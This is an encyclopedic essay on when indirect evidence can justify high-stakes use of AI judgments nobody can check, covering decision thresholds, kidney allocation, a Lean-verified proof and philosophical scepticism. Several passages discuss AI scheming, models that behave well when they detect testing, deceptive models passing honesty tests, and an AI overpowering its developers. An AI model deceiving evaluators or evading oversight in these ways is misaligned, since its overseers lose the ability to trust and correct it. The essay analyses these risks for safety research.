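# Whether indirect evidence can justify high-stakes use of AI judgments that no one can check

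## What makes an AI judgment impossible to check

People act on judgments made by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including forecasts, diagnoses, credit decisions, recommendations about who should receive a scarce treatment, and assessments of other AI systems. Often someone can check whether the system is right before much depends on its judgment. For example, a programmer can run the code, or a doctor can order a biopsy. Sometimes nobody can check in time, because the right answer becomes known only after the decision, or never. People who want to use the judgment must then rely on evidence about its source, such as the system's record on similar questions. Statisticians, philosophers, safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether such evidence can ever be enough when a mistake would kill people.

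*Ground truth is* the correct answer to a question, known independently of the system being judged. If an AI reads a scan as showing cancer, a biopsy supplies the ground truth. An *unverifiable judgment* is an AI output that nobody can compare with ground truth before someone must act on it. Whether a judgment is unverifiable depends on timing as well as subject. A forecast of the winter's flu season, for example, is unverifiable in October but easy to score in May. *Indirect evidence* is evidence about the reliability of the source rather than the judgment itself. It includes track records, tests on similar tasks, agreement between methods and comparisons with human experts. The *fallback* is what would happen without the AI, usually a decision by people who also make mistakes. *Deference* means acting on the AI's judgment without independently checking it.

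A person can defer to a system without trusting it in the full sense. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) follow philosophers who distinguish reliance, which is a prediction based on past performance, from trust, which also involves beliefs about the other party's motives and values. They call trust justified when the evidence available to the person gives good reason for it. They also note that people need less trust as the evidence grows, which implies that a complete check would remove the need for trust.

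Ground truth is harder to establish for decisions than for facts. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study that uses language models as its example, considers two ways of scoring decisions. One is to compile a key of correct choices, which is often impractical. The other is to look at how the decisions turned out, which measures the result rather than the quality of the decision. A surgeon who recommends an operation with a 95% success rate has not made a mistake if the patient is among the other 5%. So even when the outcome is known, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the decision was good.

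### Five obstacles

The simplest obstacle is delay. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. Anyone who read that forecast in 2023 had to wait three years for the result, and a single result cannot show whether 50% was the right probability. Judging the model's accuracy requires the outcomes of many forecasts, and by the time they are known, its developer may have replaced it.

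Waiting does not help when the decision determines which outcomes anyone gets to see. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan (Wei, 2020, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*). Suppose a bank approved 700 of 1,000 applicants, and an AI would have approved 60 of the 300 whom the bank refused. The bank's records cannot show whether those 60, on whom the AI and the bank disagree, would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes it in bail decisions, where courts observe rearrest or failure to appear only among defendants they release. A similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, arises when doctors give the definitive test only to some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the literature on verification bias to 1983 and cites later work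 in which scoring a clinical model only on patients with known outcomes substantially distorted its apparent accuracy.

Other questions depend on values, so experts who agree on every fact may still disagree about the answer. For example, two patients may be eligible for one donated kidney when one is younger and the other has children to support. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), whose rules govern organ allocation in the United States, uses at least two principles. Its *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution* defines utility as the greatest net benefit to the community and equity as a fair pattern of distribution. The two can conflict, and national allocation systems balance them in different ways. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models on 14 such pairs, in which the patients differed in age,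 drinking habits or number of dependents. About 17% of the human choices went against the majority, while the share for the eight models compared ranged from 0.2% to 6%. A model's rate of agreement with the majority can't establish whether its judgments are right, because whether the majority is right is part of the dispute.

A judgment can also be impossible to check because it lies beyond human ability. When a chess engine plays better than any person, nobody can reliably say whether a particular move was correct, even though anyone can see who won the game. Fluri and colleagues found a partial solution. Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns and no castling rights leaves each side's chances unchanged, so an engine should rate all the versions alike. They tried this on 200,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).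 In 0.6% of cases, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. At least one of those ratings must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which. In a position from a master-level game, the engine's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move the engine had recommended. Consistency tests like these can expose an error without any ground truth, but they cannot confirm that an answer is correct, since a system may be consistently wrong.

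Finally, some decisions are made only once, or only once before the harm is done. Releasing a much more capable AI model may be one of them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, observe that developers cannot safely put such a model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Scientists can normally tolerate mistakes because later work corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's relativity in 1905 led them to give up the idea. Their mistake did little damage in the meantime. If developers wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe, they may not discover the mistake until it causes a catastrophe.

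### Proofs that a program can check

A judgment can be difficult and still be checkable. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it came with no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge instead released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which an author spells out a proof so completely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step.

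A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out the week before in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib.
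- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
- Does it prove that exact statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the checks on university servers. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. He published his scripts so anyone can rerun the checks.

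None of this required anyone to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, or to follow the argument. The result would have been the same if a careless or dishonest author had submitted the same file. This is a check of the judgment itself, and Claude's track record in mathematics adds nothing to it.

People still have to answer Buzzard's opening question. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that error quickly, since nobody can prove a false statement. But a formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended one would pass every machine check. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI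 had not claimed that it did. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was short enough for experts to vet. No one has a comparable statement of what it means for a kidney to go to the right patient, or for an AI model to be safe.

### A kidney and the next model

The American Kidney Fund (2026) counts 97,059 Americans on the waiting list for a kidney, and 21,856 transplants from deceased donors in 2025. Yet *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 30% of the kidneys surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. Part of the reason is that a kidney deteriorates while the organisation handling it offers it to compatible patients one at a time, in an order set by national rules. If the staff expect this process to take too long, they may place the kidney out of sequence, which can save the organ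 but passes over people with a better claim to it.

Pollack and colleagues built a system to advise on that choice. It estimates the probability *p* that some patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. They assign a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue and a penalty of β to taking an easily placed one out of it. The expected penalty is 1 − *p* for staying in the queue and β*p* for leaving it. Staying is the better choice when 1 − *p* ≤ β*p*, or *p* ≥ 1/(1 + β). They mostly use β = 0.5, which treats risking an organ as twice as bad as bypassing the queue unnecessarily and puts the threshold at two thirds.

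Data can inform *p*. They cannot settle β, which expresses how much fairness to the people in the queue matters against the risk of wasting an organ. Even *p* describes what patients and surgeons did with past offers, and the authors warn against treating those decisions as ground truth, since they record what people did and may differ from what people should have done. If a kidney went down the queue and ended in the bin, the records do not show what would have happened had it left the queue early. The fallback has faults too. Staff already take kidneys out of sequence on their own judgment, researchers have found socioeconomic differences among the people who receive them, and the national annual data report from OPTN/SRTR calls the practice a growing concern. (In this study "defer" means that the AI hands a case to someone else, the reverse of deference to the AI.)

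Judging whether the next AI model is safe to deploy raises the same question, with much less evidence. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which the current model helps human researchers study its successor. They use all the available evidence to produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new model is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues define "safe" as not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer releases the new model, which then helps assess the next one, and people do less of the work each round. A wrong assessment could therefore lead to an unsafe model helping to assess its successor.

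The evidence measures the property that matters only indirectly, through honesty tests, experiments on smaller models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone has to decide what these results imply about behaviour in the world. The paper calls this a *hard-to-supervise task*, meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and that humans assess with systematic errors. It puts proving a theorem at the opposite end of the scale. It adds that an AI's case for the safety of a very advanced model might rest on concepts that people cannot follow. The alternatives are to rely on human researchers, who are unreliable at the same task, or to hold the model back.

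The two cases differ most in how much harm a mistake can do and how much anyone can learn from it. A bad kidney decision harms a few people, and thousands of similar decisions each year leave a record to learn from, though it has gaps. A bad release could do far more harm before anyone notices, and there may be no earlier release similar enough to learn from.

Views differ on whether anyone should defer to an AI in cases like these. One view is that nobody should act on a judgment with grave consequences unless someone has checked it. A more permissive view allows deference, but only to a source shown to be reliable on judgments of that kind. Others would defer whenever the expected benefit, compared with the fallback, exceeds the expected harm.

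## Decision theory: how much confidence the stakes require

Deferring whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm amounts to a rule about confidence. Suppose an AI system is either trustworthy on some task or not, and the people deciding whether to use it put the probability that it is trustworthy at *p*. Let *G* be what they gain over the fallback if it is trustworthy, and *L* what they lose against the fallback if it isn't. The expected value of using the AI is then *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The fallback is the baseline, so its value is zero. Using the AI is better when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

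*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

The right-hand side is the *confidence threshold*, the probability of trustworthiness above which using the AI is better than the fallback. It depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*, so nobody has to put an absolute value on either.

| Loss ÷ gain (*L*/*G*) | Confidence threshold | Tolerable chance that the AI is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
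| 99 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | about 1 in a million |

Medicine has had this formula since the 1970s. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer, who derived it for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick person and *H* the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula with *B* in place of *G* and *H* in place of *L*. Doctors often apply such thresholds by instinct. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* notes that they may treat a patient for malaria when malaria is fairly unlikely, because it can kill quickly, but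 want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung. The two-thirds threshold in the kidney system is another instance of the formula, with a loss of 1 and a gain of 0.5.

People often can't put numbers on the possible loss *L* and the possible gain *G*. Nixon and colleagues therefore start from the probability and calculate the ratio at which the decision would change. Their example is a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has about a 6% chance of developing them. Since 0.94/0.06 is about 16, antibiotics make sense only if wrongly withholding them would be at least 16 times as bad as wrongly giving them. They doubt that it would be, and recommend waiting. If someone is 95% sure of an AI system, using it makes sense only if the possible loss is less than 19 times the possible gain, since 0.95/0.05 is 19. A committee that could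 never agree on how bad a wrongful death would be might still agree on whether the loss is less than 19 times the gain.

The threshold also depends on how good the fallback is. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 10 would die if a trustworthy AI chose their treatment and 110 if an untrustworthy one did. If 20 would die with doctors working alone, then *G* is 10 lives, *L* is 90, and the threshold is 90%. If 60 would die with the doctors, *G* and *L* are both 50 and the threshold drops to 50%. If 110 or more would, the AI is worth using no matter how little anyone trusts it. So a clinic without a specialist may reasonably rely on an AI that a teaching hospital should refuse, even if both have the same evidence about it.

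The formula is easy to misuse if "trustworthy" is vague. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against using it when doctors define a disease partly by the outcome that treatment should prevent, because the same risk is then counted in both the probability and the harm. Something similar can happen with AI. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, the flaw would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units. Someone who multiplies the probability of disaster (1%) by the average harm from a flaw (100) gets 1 unit, a tenth of the correct figure.

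How much evidence it takes to reach a threshold depends on the starting odds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the threshold to the release of an AI model when an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a delay. The odds that the model is unsafe must then fall to 1 to 100. Suppose the odds start out even, and an unsafe model would give a harmful answer to 1% of test prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, it would take 915 prompts without a single harmful answer to shift the odds that far. If an unsafe release were a million times as bad as a delay, it would take 2,743 prompts, about three times as many. But if both harm rates were a tenth as high, the original threshold would require about 9,200. In this calculation, rare harms are a bigger obstacle than high stakes. But the calculation assumes that test results are independent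 and that the prompts resemble real use, and at a million to one, people would need to be surer of those assumptions than they can be of almost anything.

### Competence and values

A system can be untrustworthy because it is wrong about the world or because it pursues the wrong ends, but great competence can make up for some difference in ends. For example, people hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian et al., 2025) treats delegation to an AI in the same way, as a choice under uncertainty about its accuracy, its values and the options open to it.

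In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. The box is worth 2 on average, so on her own she opens it. Bob has seen one of the two values that are not in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him choose would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability. Over the twelve equally likely cases, his choices earn her about 1.92 on average. His better information doesn't quite make up for his different aims, so Alice should decide for herself.

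Slightly different numbers would reverse the answer, so whether to delegate depends on the task. Herrmann and colleagues prove that anyone willing to let an agent make every possible decision for them must believe its values are almost perfectly aligned with their own. Delegating only one kind of decision requires much less alignment. So *p* should be the probability that a system is trustworthy for a particular use. A single figure for the whole system would have to cover uses for which nobody has any evidence.

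### Who should set the threshold

Setting a threshold means judging how bad different mistakes would be. Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether the people who assess the evidence should make that judgment. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot avoid it, because evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People need to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they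 had asked themselves the question in that form. The chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is now called *inductive risk*.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too low for a doctor inoculating children. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, one of them gets the wrong answer. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead give both of them the probability and let each apply their own threshold. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that to report a probability of 0.95 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists need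 not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that the objection was serious.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) argues that scientists can't avoid value judgments by reporting only probabilities, because they have to make such judgments long before they have a probability to report. Its main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed dioxin to rats for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the study's count of liver tumours in female rats. Pathologists examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and got different counts each time. In 1990, seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify some of the slides and decided by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth benign makes dioxin look safer and may harm public health, while calling them all malignant may burden industry with needless rules. The slides alone can't determine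 which mistake is worse, and a regulator who sees only the final figures can't undo the pathologists' choice.

AI evaluators face the same choice when they grade borderline answers. Kaur notes that a stricter grader finds a higher rate of harm in the same model. Researchers' conclusions from benchmarks also carry inductive risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers a challenge in which machine-learning models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may forgo useful policies. The opposite mistake could lead governments to adopt algorithms that harm the people they were meant to help.

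The dispute continues. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument has real faults, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) answer a critic who wants value-free risk assessment. They concede some of his points but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

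Jeffrey's division of labour has a lot in its favour for AI, since many users with different stakes rely on the same system. Evaluators would report probabilities, and each user would decide what probability is high enough to act on. A developer who certifies a model as "safe" has instead chosen one threshold for everyone. But Douglas's point means that users need to know more than the probability, including what the evaluators counted as a failure and which way they resolved doubtful cases. Otherwise users may apply a strict threshold to a probability that lenient grading has already raised.

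### Trying the system first

Besides using the AI or not using it, people can often start small and find out more. Economists have studied this option mainly in environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed why uncertainty can justify holding back from an irreversible development. The value of the information gained by delaying such a commitment is called *quasi-option value* or, more loosely, option value.

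The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost–benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. The owner can clear a preserved forest later but cannot restore a cleared one. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be of little value, while clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a promise to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out is worth 230, because the owner can then choose the better option in each case.

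A pilot can do the same for an AI system. Suppose *p* = 0.9, *G* = 10 and *L* = 200. The threshold is 200/210, or about 95%, so 90% confidence is not enough, and full deployment has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. Now suppose the users can run a pilot first. If the system is trustworthy, they gain 8 instead of 10, because some of the benefit comes later. If it is untrustworthy and they notice in time, they lose 5. If they don't notice, they go on to deploy it fully and lose 200. Writing *c* for the chance that they catch the fault, the value of the pilot is

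0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × [5*c* + 200(1 − *c*)] = 19.5*c* − 12.8.

If they catch 95% of faults, the pilot is worth about +5.7, so a system that was not good enough to deploy becomes worth trying. The confidence they need falls from 95% to about 65%. The pilot breaks even when they catch about 66% of faults. If they catch none, it is worth −12.8, which is worse than deploying the system straight away, because they give up some of the benefit without preventing any of the harm.

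Being able to reverse a decision is useful only to people who can tell that it was wrong. This is a serious problem for unverifiable judgments, because whatever prevents anyone from checking a judgment beforehand may also hide the error afterwards. The OECD chapter makes the general point that delay gains nothing when it cannot resolve the ignorance. A bank, for example, can pilot a lending system for years without learning whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A pilot works much better for a system that forecasts hospital admissions, because staff can count the patients a week later.

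The catch rate must also apply to the faults that matter. Testers can most easily estimate how often they catch ordinary mistakes, because these are common. A 95% success rate with ordinary mistakes is poor evidence that testers would catch a model that behaves well during the pilot because it has detected that people are watching. Even with ordinary faults, Herrmann and colleagues observe, learning by trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because a single trial may do too much harm.

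### Many decisions at once

An AI system usually makes the same kind of decision many times, and its mistakes may not be independent of each other. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 decisions a year, with an expected error rate of 1%. One makes its mistakes independently, so it makes about 100 in most years and almost never more than 150. The other has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes every decision wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is 100 a year for both, so if each mistake does the same harm however many there are, expected value gives no reason to prefer either system.

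The harm per mistake often rises with the number of mistakes. Suppose a health service can deal with 200 mistakes a year, each doing 1 unit of harm, and every mistake beyond that does 10 units because nobody is left to deal with it. The system with independent errors still does about 100 units of harm a year. The other system makes 10,000 mistakes in a bad year, which do 200 + 98,000 = 98,200 units of harm. A bad year has a 1% chance, so the expected harm is 982 units a year, almost ten times as much. A threshold derived from the harm done by a single mistake would be far too low.

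Correlated errors also make a long run of good decisions much weaker evidence than its length suggests. When mistakes are independent, a few appear early and people can react, but a shared flaw may cause none until some unusual condition triggers it everywhere. Kaur describes an extreme case in which a model detects that it is being tested and adopts a single policy for the whole test, which limits what its answers can reveal, however many there are. Replacing many doctors with one system carries a related risk, because doctors with different training and habits are less likely to make the same mistake on the same day.

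### When nobody can pin down the probability

The formula requires a value for *p*, and sometimes no single value is defensible. Jeffrey reported that the leading school of statisticians in his day thought this was common. Experts might be able to say only that the probability lies somewhere between 80% and 99%. That range is enough to decide whether to use the AI if the threshold is 67%, since every value in the range is high enough, or if it is 99.9999%, since none is. But if the threshold falls inside the range, the decision depends on which value is used. With *G* = 10 and *L* = 90, for example, the threshold is 90%, and the expected value of using the AI runs from −10 at a probability of 80% to +9 at 99%.

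One cautious response would be to compare the upper end of a risk estimate, rather than the average, with the limit on acceptable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions both options. It also suggests that regulators could bar AI from some uses when risk estimates are very uncertain, even if the estimated risk is not yet critical. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers' criteria for accepting risk from the most advanced models often have no safety margin. Their frameworks also tend to judge each risk separately, with no stated limit on the total. Small risks can add up, since ten independent risks of 1% each give a nearly 10% chance that at least one occurs.

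The statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule is even more cautious. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic for general use, because following the rule means treating nature as an opponent who knows what people fear and arranges the world accordingly. He allowed that extreme caution might sometimes be right, but said nobody had explained when.

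A misaligned AI is a plausible candidate, since it could be such an opponent. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who doesn't know whether an AI wants to help or to do harm. In its opening example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient scores 1 if the treatment works for them and −1 if it doesn't. The designer gives the AI a characteristic that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, without knowing how it relates to the treatment. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients for whom the treatment works and the AI reports this, for an average score of 0.4. At worst, the AI reports that the treatment works for two thirds of the larger group, when it works for none of them. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits the known total and checking it against past data doesn't reveal the error. The designer treats the whole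 group and scores −0.6. Ignoring the AI and treating nobody scores 0. A designer who weighs the best case against the worst should use the AI only if the best case gets more than 60% of the weight, which is *L*/(*L* + *G*) again. Past data can't determine that weight, which reflects the designer's attitude to the unknown as much as a belief.

Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many people the AI can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI learns only a characteristic that picks out 1% of them, it can cause at most 1% to get the wrong treatment. Unlike a pilot, this limit protects people even if nobody ever notices the fault, but it also reduces the possible benefit. In the simpler cases they study, where a group's need for treatment is clearly low or clearly high, benefit and harm shrink in proportion, so the threshold doesn't change. Limiting exposure changes the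 decision mainly when harm grows faster than exposure, as with the overstretched health service.

Gathering better evidence may be preferable to applying any of these rules. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) treats confidence as a judgment about whether the evidence is sufficient for a decision, and distinguishes it from a probability about the world. The confidence required depends on how much the decision matters and how much worse one possible error would be than another. When the evidence falls short, people can gather more, put off the decision or add other safeguards. This approach doesn't help someone who has to decide today, but it does distinguish a 90% estimate based on thousands of relevant cases from one that is little more than a guess.

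### Catastrophe and the cost of waiting

As *L* grows, the threshold approaches 100%. If a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, only certainty is enough. But the fallback may also carry some risk of catastrophe, and then this standard rules out both options. It makes more sense to compare the two risks. Suppose the staff of a dangerous plant have a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, and with an AI in control the chance would be 1 in 10,000. The worse the disaster, the stronger the case for the AI. If the figures were reversed, the same reasoning would favour the staff. When the stakes are very high, the decision depends on the difference between two small probabilities, and there is usually little evidence about either.

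Advocates of precaution object to using expected value here because it allows enough ordinary benefit to outweigh a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose a system would bring a gain of 1 if it is trustworthy and a loss of a million if it isn't, and there is a 1 in 2 million chance that it isn't. The expected value of using it is about +0.5, which favors using it. But if people accept 100,000 independent gambles like this, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5%, and after a catastrophe there may be no further gambles to make up the loss. A defender of expected value can correctly answer that *L* should include everything the catastrophe would prevent, which raises the threshold. But nobody can estimate such an *L* to within a factor of a thousand, and a decision that depends on it is hardly more rigorous than a simple prohibition.

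The main reply to precaution is that waiting can do irreversible harm too. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should put off controlling global warming until the science improves. Delay would avoid spending money that they could never recover, but some of the damage from warming in the meantime would be permanent. Similarly, if developers spend years testing a medical AI that works, patients it would have saved die in the meantime. The benefit of waiting may also be smaller than it looks, since the developer may replace the system before a long study is finished.

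Precaution is most persuasive when the fallback is tolerable and waiting is likely to produce useful evidence. Neither condition holds when staff are deciding where to send a donated kidney that is deteriorating. A developer deciding whether to release a new AI model may meet both, since it can keep the current model in service while it runs more tests. The case for holding the new model back is weaker if a less careful rival would release something similar in the meantime, because delay would then not preserve the current situation.

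## Philosophical arguments about relying on a source one cannot check

The threshold formula needs a value for *p*, the probability that the AI is trustworthy. A sceptic doubts that anyone can have good grounds for a particular value when nobody can check the AI's judgments. If the sceptic is right, people who say they are 95% sure that such a system is trustworthy are guessing, and comparing their guess with a threshold doesn't make it better founded.

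### The sceptic's argument

People measure how reliable a source is by comparing some of its answers with the truth. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. If nobody ever learns whether it rained, nobody can tell from the forecasts, however many there are, whether the forecaster is any good. Similarly, if nobody ever checks any of an AI's answers to some class of questions, nobody can measure how often those answers are right.

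An AI that does well when people test it on questions they can check may still fail on questions they can't. Similarly, a glass thermometer may be accurate at every temperature from 0 to 100 degrees and still melt in a furnace. No one could predict this from its accuracy record alone, because the glass never melts at those lower temperatures.

Asking an AI how sure it is, or having a similar AI review its work, is a circular way to establish its reliability. People would need a reason to believe those answers too, and an unreliable source can say it is reliable as easily as a reliable one can.

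Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a well-known version of this argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. People would want an AI much more capable than themselves for things they can't do, he argues, so its plans would rely on facts and options unknown to them. They could not consider every possibility it had considered or trace all the effects of its plans. They could foresee all the effects of a plan only if the AI were much weaker than people in that domain. He thinks that the most important task for a powerful AI would be to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, and that no plan powerful enough to do this is simple enough for people to check before it is carried out.

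Yudkowsky doesn't think testing weaker systems solves the problem. Some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. For example, an AI can't seriously consider overpowering its developers until it has a real chance of succeeding. An AI that understands its situation can also deliberately mislead people, even about whether it has that understanding. If a sufficiently powerful AI turns out to be dangerous, there may be no survivors to learn from the mistake.

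Other researchers think checking is easier than this. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes most of its author's disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano to Christiano's belief that solutions are generally easy to verify. The Riemann hypothesis is a good example for his side, because it stayed open from 1859 until November 2026, but computers checked Claude's Lean proof within about a day of its release. Still, a solution can be much easier to check than to find and remain too hard to check in time. The quality of a plan also depends on its effects, unlike the correctness of a proof. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that some AI safety research is easier to evaluate than the rest, and is more optimistic about giving that part to AI. Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing for outputs that people can judge only by their effects on the world.

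### What success elsewhere can show

A system's success on checkable questions can be evidence that it is reliable on uncheckable ones, even though it could succeed on the first and fail on the second. An observation makes a hypothesis more probable whenever it is more likely to occur if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a system that is reliable on the uncheckable questions has a 90% chance of passing a test on checkable ones, and an unreliable system has a 30% chance. A pass then triples the odds that the system is reliable. If the odds started out even, they become 3 to 1, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the system is unreliable.

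Passing a test is evidence about a system's reliability unless an unreliable system would be just as likely to pass. A deceptive model that behaves well to win people's trust may be as likely to pass an honesty test as an honest model, in which case even a thousand passes would not help distinguish the two. If the deceptive model gave itself away in 1% of tests, independently each time, 300 passes would turn even odds into about 20 to 1 in favour of honesty. But the passes can't show whether a deceptive model would fail that often. To find out, testers need another kind of evidence, which honest and deceptive models would produce at different rates.

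The sceptic's premise that nobody ever checks an answer in the class is also often false. In October, people can check last winter's flu forecast even though they can't yet check this winter's. A bank could lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. This would cost money, but it would provide outcomes that the bank's records lack. The premise holds without qualification only where no answer can ever be obtained, as with some questions of value, or where the first wrong answer would be a catastrophe.

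### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people can trust computer simulations without following how they reach their results, even though simulations involve far more steps than anyone could inspect. Their argument is relevant to AI, which many people distrust because they can't follow how it reaches its answers. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to people who don't know all the elements that bear on whether its results deserve belief, and he argues that most processes in computational science are opaque to every human being.

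Durán and Formanek build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, the theory that people are justified in a belief if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good espresso today, the next one will probably be good too, but a good cup from a bad machine is just luck. *Computational reliabilism* applies the theory to computer simulations. It holds that people are justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation, even if nobody can trace its steps.

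In Goldman's theory, the process only has to be reliable. Nobody needs a reason to think that it is. This doesn't help people who are deciding whether to use an AI, since they can't tell from the theory whether they have a good machine or a bad one. Durán and Formanek therefore require reasons for believing that the methods used to establish reliability are themselves reliable. They name four sources of such reasons, and each runs into trouble when there is no ground truth:

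- Verification and validation. Verification shows that a program correctly solves the mathematical model it is based on. That works when someone has written down the equations, but nobody has equations for the right choice between two kidney patients. Validation usually compares the results with measurements, which are exactly what is missing.
- Robustness, or agreement between different models. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and the other represented populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second had 5% to 10% more of the population affected. But the researchers gave both simulations the same starting conditions, so an error there would have misled both.
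- A history of successes and failures. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one.
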